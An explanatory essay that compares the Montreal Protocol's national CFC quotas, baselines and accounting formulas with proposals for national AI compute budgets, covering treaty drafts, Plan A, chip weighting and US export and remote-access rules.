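# The Montreal Protocol's national quotas as a precedent for national compute budgets

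## The ozone treaty and the idea of a national compute budget

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits how much ozone-destroying chemical each country may make and use. Each country's quota is based on its own past level and falls in steps. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed international limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence, and a few of their proposals come close to national quotas. Few published works compare the two in any detail, so much of the answer to whether governments could ration computing power country by country, as they once rationed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), has to be inferred from the treaty's text and from what countries did under it.

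### What the treaty was for

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They are very stable, and rain does not wash them out of the air, so over two to five years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 molecules of ozone, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Basic Ozone Layer Science*. Stratospheric ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Since the early 1980s, a large area of very thin ozone, the "ozone hole", has opened over Antarctica every southern spring.

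In the 1970s the United States and several other countries began by banning CFCs only as spray-can propellants. The bans did not limit total world production, which kept rising, according to the EPA, because manufacturers found new uses for the chemicals in refrigeration, fire suppression and foam.

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to share research and observations on the ozone layer, but it didn't limit their output of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, which twenty-four countries signed on 16 September 1987, introduced limits. At the time, the world was making more than 1.8 million tonnes of these chemicals a year, according to *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection*, a report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The protocol's members, which include the European Union, are called "parties". It now limits more than a hundred chemicals,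 called "controlled substances". Developed and developing countries follow different timetables, but the commitments bind both, according to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol*.

Every country had joined by 16 September 2009, bringing the number of parties to 196. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists the two ozone treaties as the first in United Nations history to achieve universal membership. There are now 198 parties. According to the Secretariat, the treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, told the parties at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer heals slowly. The Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* puts its return to 1980 levels at about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

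### Compute, and two ways to limit it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. It can be measured as an amount or as a capacity, and the two are easy to confuse. An amount of compute is a number of operations, written FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications). Capacity is the number of operations a machine can do each second, written FLOP per second. The difference is like that between distance and speed.

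AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that most calculations in AI can run in parallel, and that AI chips are processors that are especially efficient at this. Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, has become a common yardstick, so people count other chips in "H100-equivalents". The same chips can be used for training, which produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers over many examples, and for inference, which is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

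People who want to limit AI often propose limiting compute because, unlike algorithms, it can be counted. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure compute by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies hold large amounts.

A per-run threshold limits the compute that goes into one AI model, whatever else its developer or country does. The European Union's AI Act has a mild version, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A national compute budget instead caps the compute that a whole country may make, install or use in a set period.

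A country can comply with a limit on individual training runs and still exceed a national compute budget, or the reverse. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Country A has 50 developers, and each carries out 20 runs in a year at 9 × 10²³ FLOP per run. Together they use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 1,000 runs without breaking the rule. Country B has one developer, who trains a single model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Country B is in breach, although country A used 450 times as much compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Country A's total is nine times that amount.

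If run *i* uses *c*ᵢ FLOP, a threshold *T* requires *c*ᵢ ≤ *T* for every run. The threshold doesn't limit the number of runs, so *n* runs just under it use nearly *n* × *T* FLOP in total. A yearly budget *B* instead requires the sum of all the year's *c*ᵢ, plus the year's inference compute if the budget covers it, to be at most *B*.

A country's total compute could matter even if every training run is small, for at least three reasons. Researchers use small runs to test new training methods, and a better method produces a more capable model with the same compute. Inference does not count towards a training threshold, however many copies of a model a country runs. Finally, the chips used for a thousand small runs could instead be used for one large one. If country A left the agreement and managed to pool its chips, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about forty days.

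A budget also leaves a gap. Country B could use its entire annual budget of 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model, at a hundred times the threshold. CFCs didn't pose this problem because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same harm whether it leaks from one factory or from many thousands of refrigerators, so a national total is a good measure of the damage. With compute, one run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a hundred runs of 10²⁴ use the same total but produce very different models. A compute agreement would therefore probably need both a budget and a threshold, whereas the ozone treaty could manage with totals.

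### The proposals so far

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty, caps the compute for each AI system rather than anyone's total. States would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, whether for civilian or military purposes. For systems between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The draft's definition of compute includes running models, but both thresholds refer only to the compute needed to develop them. States would also report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are, and would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. The two treaties he drew on, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention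 of 1993, are both arms agreements.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) used the 10²⁴ figure again two years later. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would constrain developers immediately, because some existing models took more compute than this to train. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

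Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The limit is so low because 16 H100s running at full speed need only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would first check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Inference on existing models could continue. The training limits would also allow country A's thousand small runs, provided the coalition approved them. Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms could keep improving models, so they would restrict research as well. They think the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will does not exist.

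*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name thresholds. One is the plan by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (a different text from the 2023 treaty) and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the figures from all four, along with those from the 2023 draft and from Plan A, a July 2026 scenario that works quite differently.

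| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored or licensed above | Unit that the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | One AI system |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s | One run; one group of chips |
| *Building the Pause Button*, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | One run |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | One run; processing speed |
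| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | One run; processing speed |
| Plan A, 2026 | Fourfold yearly growth in production; for the United States, 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032 | Not a threshold: nearly all AI chips sit in audited data centres | One country |

The thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that people know little about where the danger begins. None of the thresholds in the first five rows is a national total. But Koopmanschap and Barten find that two of the eight proposals, the Scher plan and *Building the Pause Button*, include caps on chip production, which are a step towards a budget.

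Plan A goes further. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by acting together. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who did some of the writing, describes the design. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which looks feasible because so few companies design or make them. They would trace existing chips (the planners think they could find 98.5 per cent) and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies would continue training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments would pause at about the level of the best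 human experts. Other countries would join with little say, in return for benefits that include a share of the compute.

The budget itself is a cap on production. Member countries hold their total production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year, and companies need permits, which they can trade, according to a passage of the plan quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Consumer chips would stay outside the cap unless their production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan gives one doubling a year instead of a fourfold rise. They may mean economic growth, since they put GDP growth at about 85 per cent in the same passage, and the plan's own figure is the safer one to use for chips.

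Fourfold growth each year is a very loose ceiling by the standards of the ozone treaty, since it compounds to a factor of 256 in four years. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and the American ceiling for 2032 would be around 250 times that number. Plan A would slow an expansion, whereas the Montreal quotas cut production of most of the chemicals to almost nothing. The plan also assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, and a Semafor columnist thought it read "a bit like a fairy tale".

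Other writers would set limits on companies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for AI firms, mainly to reward efficiency, cut energy use and help smaller players compete. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) mentions newer plans for pacing AI that would hold research to less than 20 per cent of compute. Such a cap would restrict how chips are used without limiting their number.

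### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no treaty sets a national compute budget. The closest equivalent was a unilateral US export control of January 2025, which set country quotas for AI chips. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing the technology conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unachievable. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was less dismissive of the idea, because fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting. In October, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) was still discussing how Washington might get Beijing to agree to any deal.

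Much of the disagreement is about what China would gain. Plan A predicts that China will accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, also assumes that China is behind, but warns that it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Salib thinks China will refuse any deal that keeps it in second place for good. If he is right, whether there is an agreement could depend on how national shares are calculated. Quotas based on past levels, as in the ozone treaty, would then be hard to sell to China because they preserve the existing order.

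NIPP's more basic objection is that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This objection is stronger against copying a missile treaty than against copying Montreal, because CFCs were also an industrial input, with uses from refrigeration to firefighting, and governments still counted and capped them. This reply to NIPP is an inference, not a cited author's argument.

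How they did it is a matter of particular mechanisms. The article numbers are those in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the text of the treaty:

- the quantities that count against a quota, called production and consumption (Articles 1 and 3)
- baselines, meaning the past or averaged levels from which quotas follow, and the national ceilings (Articles 2 to 2J)
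- later deadlines for developing countries, and a fund to help them comply (Articles 5 and 10)
- transfers of production rights from one party to another, which the treaty calls industrial rationalization (Articles 1 and 2)
- uses outside the quota, such as feedstock, which is a controlled substance used up in making another chemical
- data reports, import and export licences, restrictions on trade with non-members, and a procedure for breaches (Articles 4, 4B, 7 and 8)
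- the discovery of production that nobody declared, for which the treaty has no article of its own
- scientific reviews, and adjustments that change the limits for all parties without a new round of ratification (Articles 2 and 6)

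## What the quotas count

The Montreal Protocol's limits apply to what each country makes, imports and exports. They don't apply directly to emissions, even though CFCs do their damage after they escape into the air and the preamble gives control of "total global emissions" as the aim.

The reason is practical. A refrigerator may leak for years or lose all its gas in a scrapyard, and nobody can meter millions of refrigerators. Factories were much easier to watch. According to a set of law-course notes, *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*, only a limited number in the world could make CFCs in the late 1980s, so governments could monitor the quantities.

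Measuring CFCs at the factory also loses little information, because nearly every tonne produced eventually reaches the air unless someone destroys it or turns it into another chemical. A limit on production therefore limits emissions, with a delay. The treaty regulates emissions directly for one chemical, HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in some chemical plants and can also be measured there. Since 2020, countries with such plants have had to ensure that the gas is destroyed as far as practicable.

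Negotiators still had to choose which quantity to limit. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes a strong debate in which the United States wanted controls on particular uses, starting with spray cans, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. The negotiators eventually limited both production and consumption so that no region would gain a disproportionate commercial advantage. If they had limited only production, manufacturers could have served customers at home first and left importing countries short, and if they had limited only consumption, a country's factories could have made unlimited amounts for export.

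### The formulas

Article 1 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines the two quantities:

production = amount made − amount destroyed by approved methods − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Recycled chemicals do not count as production. A tonne counts as consumption in the year it is produced or imported, even if it is stored rather than used. When one member exports to another, the exporter's consumption falls and the importer's rises by the same amount, so if all trade is between members, the world's consumption equals its production.

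Article 3 weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer relative to a tonne of CFC-11. ODP depends on how fast the chemical reaches the stratosphere and how efficiently it destroys ozone there (Gallagher, *Houston Journal of International Law*, 1991). CFC-12 has an ODP of 1.0, CFC-113 of 0.8 and halon-1301, a firefighting gas, of 10. Each country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ODP and adds up the results to get a total in ODP-tonnes.

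Suppose that a country makes two kinds of CFC in a year, destroys none and uses none as feedstock.

| | CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) | CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) | Total in ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 100 t | 40 t | 100 + 32 = 132 |
| Imported | 20 t | 0 t | 20 |
| Exported | 30 t | 0 t | 30 |

Its production is 132 ODP-tonnes, and its consumption is 132 + 20 − 30 = 122.

The limits apply to groups of similar chemicals, not to each chemical. The five CFCs in the original treaty form one group, so a country with a production limit of 132 could cut CFC-12 to 68 tonnes and raise CFC-113 to 80 tonnes, which count as 64 towards the limit. As the OECD points out, countries could give up the chemicals that were easiest to replace first, which made the phase-out cheaper. They could not offset extra halons by making fewer CFCs, because halons are in a separate group with its own limit.

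The weights did not have to be exact. A note to the treaty's first list of chemicals calls them "estimates based on existing knowledge", and the parties can adjust them. Where scientists could give only a range for a chemical, the treaty uses the highest value.

In 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and warm the climate but barely affect ozone. They kept the formulas for production and consumption but changed the unit, weighting each HFC by its global warming potential instead of its ODP. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675.

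### Exports to countries outside the treaty

Subtracting exports makes sense if the importing country adds them to its own total, but a country outside the treaty has no such total. Before 1993, a member could sell CFCs to such a country, subtract them from its own consumption and supply more to its own customers.

Since 1 January 1993, members have not been able to subtract exports to non-members. If 10 of the 30 tonnes in the example go to a non-member, the country subtracts only 20, and its consumption is 132 instead of 122. To get back to 122, it would have to supply 10 tonnes less at home. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to encourage exporting countries to persuade their customers to join.

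The rule had little effect on the original CFCs, because a ban on exporting them to non-members began on the same day. It mattered for longer with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to the ozone layer, because the ban on exporting those to non-members began only in 2004.

### Chips, capacity or operations

These formulas apply to compute only by analogy. A national budget could limit the number of chips a country makes or acquires in a year, the computing capacity it has installed, or the number of operations it runs in a year.

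Operations are the closest counterpart to emissions, since an unused chip trains nothing, but they are also the hardest to measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI, and finds that counting operations on the chip still needs research. H100s do contain counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone with firmware access can reach them.

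One proposed design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, and each block would run down a usage allowance as the chip worked. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. But Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Governments could use cruder measures today. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, though these records do not cover companies that own their machines. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but Ansari warns that governments cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

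Capacity is easier to count than operations, because inspectors would need an inventory of chips but no meters to record their use. It also sets a ceiling on operations. One H100 running at full speed all year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a country with 100,000 of them can use at most 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. In practice it will use less, because chips spend time idle or waiting for data. Limiting capacity limits operations much as limiting CFC production limited emissions.

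New chips are easiest of all to count, because so few companies make them.

### How few producers there are

Large chemical companies made CFCs. DuPont and Allied Signal made them in the United States, where French, Dutch and British companies also had plants. In 1987, American industry used a third of the world's CFCs, according to the OECD.

AI chip making is probably more concentrated than that. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies supply most of the high-speed memory used with them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector who could see the output of a few plants would know roughly how many AI chips are made each year.

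The concentration of production in Taiwan helps with counting, but it makes national production quotas lopsided. Taiwan would need an enormous quota and most countries would need none, so for most governments only the limit on consumption would matter. A compute agreement on the Montreal Protocol's terms might also be unable to include Taiwan, because the Protocol is open to states and regional economic organisations, and Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations.

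The concentration may not last, either. Ansari argues that the period in which it makes hardware controls feasible is shrinking and may be about as long as the most important controls take to develop.

### Why a yearly limit is not enough

The treaty's formulas, applied to chips, give a country's net additions for the year. Suppose a country makes 100,000 H100s and 40,000 of the older A100, which does about 0.3 times as many operations a second. Its production is 100,000 + 12,000 = 112,000 H100-equivalents. If it imports 20,000 H100s and exports 30,000, its consumption is 102,000.

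That figure leaves out every chip the country already had. If a country starts with no chips, adds 10 units a year under its cap, and each chip lasts five years, it has 10 units after the first year, 20 after the second and 50 after the fifth. The stock then stays at 50, because old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive. The steady stock is the yearly cap multiplied by the life of a chip. If owners run their chips for eight years instead of five, the stock grows to 80 units without anyone breaking the cap. With five-year chips and a stock of 50, if the parties cut the cap to zero, the country still has 40 units a year later and 10 after four years.

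CFCs also built up in equipment. The American equipment that depended on them in 1987 was worth more than $128 billion, according to a passage quoted by the OECD. But a tonne of CFC-12 can escape only once, however long it stays in a refrigerator, whereas an H100 can perform another 3 × 10²² operations every year it runs. Capping CFC production therefore capped the eventual damage from new CFCs, but capping chip production doesn't cap the total number of operations unless the agreement also fixes how long people may use the chips.

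The share of the chip stock that a production limit controls depends on how fast production grows. If chips last five years and production grows fourfold a year, the ceiling under Plan A, the chips in service at the end of a year would equal 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256, or about 1.33 times that year's production. Three-quarters of them would be new, so a production limit would control most of the stock. After five years of level production, only a fifth would be new. A production limit would therefore leave more of the stock uncontrolled under the tighter limits that the ozone treaty would suggest.

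The treaty accounts for stockpiling year by year. If a country makes chemicals in one year for use in a later year, they count toward its limit for the year it makes them, and may push it over that limit. UNEP's record of stockpiling covers only the excess production and consumption that countries attribute to it, not everything they hold. Four parties reported cases for 2024 and 2025.

A compute agreement would do better to limit installed capacity directly. Each year's figure would be last year's capacity, plus net additions, minus the chips that owners have retired. Under the treaty, a country can subtract only the chemicals it destroys by approved methods. A compute agreement could similarly require owners to prove that retired chips will never run again.

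American export rules have included both kinds of limit, though on companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* limited additions by letting exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Another provision, reposted by the website CustomsMobile, limited a stock by barring some approved companies from placing more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside specified countries.

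### Weights for chips

Both limits come from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule from the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security that set country quotas for AI chips. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule still shows what a compute counterpart to the ODP-tonne might look like.

The unit was total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The regulations, as posted on CustomsMobile, required an exporter applying to send chips to a country with a quota to add up the TPP of every chip bound for that country.

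The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the American chip industry, complained of a "country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how many chips they combined (SIA 2025). Any quota that weights chips by peak performance will face this complaint, because the weight reflects what a chip could do rather than how it is used. Weighting chemicals by ozone-depleting potential (ODP) had less of this problem, because a leaked chemical did the same harm whatever it had been used for.

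A single number may also be too little to measure what a chip can do. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is about 40 per cent faster, which matters a great deal for inference because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on sales to China that January, it limited case-by-case consideration to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A national budget needs a single total, so its negotiators would have to decide how to convert memory speed into operations.

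Governments that set compute budgets would also have to expect their formula for measuring compute to become outdated. In 2006 the United States replaced the measure of computer performance it used for export controls. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had become needlessly complicated for the machines of the time, partly because it included operations on short numbers. Those operations are now most of what AI chips do. Officials had considered alternatives ranging from a plain count of processors to formulas that included memory and the links between processors, but each raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

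Chipmakers can also design around a weight. In 2022 the United States restricted chip exports to China based partly on how fast a chip's links to other chips were, and Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. A chemical company could switch to a chemical that the treaty did not list, but it could not make CFC-12 with a lower ozone-depletion potential.

Chips could still be weighted despite these problems. The ozone parties worked with rough estimates and used the highest value when in doubt, and rating every chip at its peak performance is similarly cautious. But chip weights would need revision every few years, even without accounting for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

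### Compute used from abroad

Chip production plus imports minus exports measures where chips are, but not who uses them. A company can rent chips in another country over the internet without changing its own country's total.

The ozone treaty has a similar gap. Its definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside manufactured products, so importing refrigerators that contained CFC-12 did not add to a country's consumption. The CFC-12 counted toward the total of the country that filled the refrigerators, if that country was a member. It mattered little to the ozone layer which country's total included the chemical. With compute, governments can count chips where they are located if they only want to limit the world's total, but to hold the United States and China to agreed shares, they also need to know who is renting the chips.

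US export controls had the same gap for years. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre outside China could therefore rent Chinese companies chips that nobody could ship to them without a licence.

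A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The agency decides on applications case by case. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

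"Significant" computing power means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, which would take about 15 days at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Two of the proposed treaties would ban training at that level. The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system. It also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it supplies significant computing power to a Chinese company.

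For a national budget, the most useful part of this is the headquarters test, which assigns compute to the customer's country instead of the chip's location. The threshold is less useful as a model because it applies to each data centre or linked group and, like a per-run threshold, does not limit the total. Ten unconnected centres could apparently supply 11 million TPP each, nearly 7,000 H100s in all, without reaching it.

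A treaty could close this gap by adding rented compute to the formula. A country's total would be the capacity installed on its territory, plus what its companies rent abroad, minus what foreign companies rent from it. If a country has 500,000 H100-equivalents installed, its companies rent 50,000 abroad, and foreign companies rent 80,000 of those installed, its total is 470,000. If every country were a member, the totals would still add up to the world's capacity, because each chip rented across a border would be subtracted from one country's total and added to another's.

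Cloud companies would have to supply the data, and they would need to know who their customers are and who owns those customers. Ansari considers such identity checks feasible in the near term, but notes that a customer can spread its work over several providers. Governments would have to pool the companies' reports to detect this.

The 1993 rule on exports would work for compute budgets with little change. A country could not subtract chips it rents to companies from countries outside the agreement, so those chips would count against its own budget. This would give it a reason to press those countries to join.

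## Base years and national ceilings

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's yearly production and consumption to a percentage of its own figures for an earlier year or group of years, called the baseline. A country that consumed 80,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs in the base year has a ceiling of 80,000 while the limit is 100 per cent, and of 20,000 once the limit falls to 25 per cent. Developed countries mostly follow the same percentages, so negotiators did not have to negotiate a separate number for each of them, but they had to agree on the base year, which determines each country's share.

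### The 1986 baseline

The negotiators who met in Montreal in September 1987 chose 1986 as the base year. That year was already over, so no company could raise its country's quota by making more CFCs. The choice favoured the countries that had made and used the most CFCs, and it gave no credit to those that had acted early. Suppose two countries each used 100 units in the mid-1970s, and one then banned CFCs in spray cans and cut its use to 60 by 1986. Its ceiling would be 60, while the country that had done nothing would get 100.

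The limits began in July 1989 with a freeze under UNEP's *Article 2A*, which capped a country's consumption at its 1986 level. Its production could exceed the 1986 level by up to 10 per cent, but only to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party. After the freeze, the 1987 text set only two cuts, to 80 per cent of the 1986 level in mid-1993 and to 50 per cent in mid-1998.

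Neither cut took effect in that form, because the parties tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992, without a new round of ratification. They dropped the 80 per cent step, so the ceiling stayed at 100 per cent until the end of 1993, then fell to 25 per cent in January 1994 and to zero in January 1996. Between July 1989 and the end of 2000, the original schedule would have allowed a developed country a total of 9.25 times its 1986 consumption, while the revised schedule allowed five times.

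Some factories kept making CFCs after 1996. The parties could permit uses they judged essential, and developed countries could go on making CFCs for developing countries, up to their average output for that purpose in 1995–97. This second allowance fell to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005 and 15 per cent in 2007, and ended in 2010.

The parties gave the chemicals they added later their own base years. For developed countries, the main limits in the treaty as it now stands are these:

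| Chemicals | Baseline | Consumption ceiling, as a percentage of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in the original treaty | 1986 | 100 from mid-1989; 25 from 1994; 0 from 1996 |
| Halons | 1986 | 100 from 1992; 0 from 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent | 1989 | 15 from 1995; 0 from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | 1989 | 100 from 1993; 50 from 1994; 0 from 1996 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | 1991 | 100 from 1995; 75 from 1999; 50 from 2001; 30 from 2003; 0 from 2005 |
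| HCFCs | 1989 consumption, plus 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption | 100 from 1996; 65 from 2004; 25 from 2010; 10 from 2015; 0.5 from 2020; 0 from 2030 |
| HFCs | Average of 2011–13, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 90 from 2019; 60 from 2024; 30 from 2029; 20 from 2034; 15 from 2036 |

In every row, the base years had ended before the parties agreed on them. A few former Soviet republics have a slightly different HFC baseline, and their first reduction steps come later.

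The last two baselines include a share of the chemical being replaced. HCFCs were replacing CFCs, and a ceiling based only on past HCFC use would have stopped that replacement early. A country that consumed 1,000 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 of CFCs in 1989 could add 2.8% of the CFC figure, which gave it an HCFC baseline of 1,000 + 2,800 = 3,800, nearly four times its HCFC consumption that year.

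### Unfinished plants and joint ceilings

A past base year is awkward for a country that is halfway through building a factory. Article 2(6) dealt with this. Under UNEP's *Article 2*, a developed country could add the output of an unfinished plant to its 1986 production if it met four conditions:

- Construction had begun, or the contract existed, before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature.
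- National legislation had provided for the plant before 1 January 1987.
- The plant was complete by the end of 1990.
- Its output did not push the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan, running to 1990, already included new CFC plants. With about 280 million people, it could have consumed up to 140,000 ODP-tonnes a year under the last condition. The two cut-off dates kept the clause narrow, because a government that heard about it during the negotiations could still sign a building contract in time but was too late to pass the necessary law by the end of 1986.

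A similar clause for data centres would be far harder to limit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI, lists gigawatt-scale projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If a compute agreement credited every announced project, those six countries could add the equivalent of four-fifths of that capacity to their baselines. Announcing a project also takes little commitment, and some of these may never go ahead. A rule that counted only sites with a grid connection and chips already on order would be closer to Article 2(6), though this is an inference, and no government has proposed such a rule.

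Article 2(8) was written with the European Community in mind. It lets the Community's member states meet their consumption limits jointly, provided that their combined consumption stays within their combined ceilings. For example, if three members have ceilings of 100, 60 and 40, one of them can consume 130 as long as the other two together consume no more than 70. Trade within the common market cancels out in the joint total. Production limits for CFCs remained national, and member states may pool production only for HFCs. The arrangement works only if every member state and the Community itself have joined the treaty, and they must tell the Secretariat its terms before the cut in question takes effect.

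This clause would be easy to apply to compute. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will hold 37 per cent of Europe's AI compute by 2031, and Norway and Germany 9 per cent each. Under a joint ceiling, European Union members could let data centres concentrate in France, where nuclear power is plentiful, without first agreeing on a larger French quota. Norway, which is not a member, would need its own budget.

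### Base years that were still to come

Developing countries have later deadlines, ten years later for CFCs, and later baselines. UNEP's *Article 5* gives the baselines as the average of 1995–97 for CFCs, 2009–10 for HCFCs and 2020–22 for most countries' HFCs. The parties chose these years in 1987, 2007 and 2016, when each base period was at least two years away. Another group of countries, including India and the Gulf states, uses 2024–26 for HFCs, a period that ends this month.

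Choosing future years made sense because many of these countries used only small amounts of the chemicals at the time, and a past base year would have held them to those amounts. But if a country's quota depends on how much it makes and uses over the next few years, it has a reason to make and use more.

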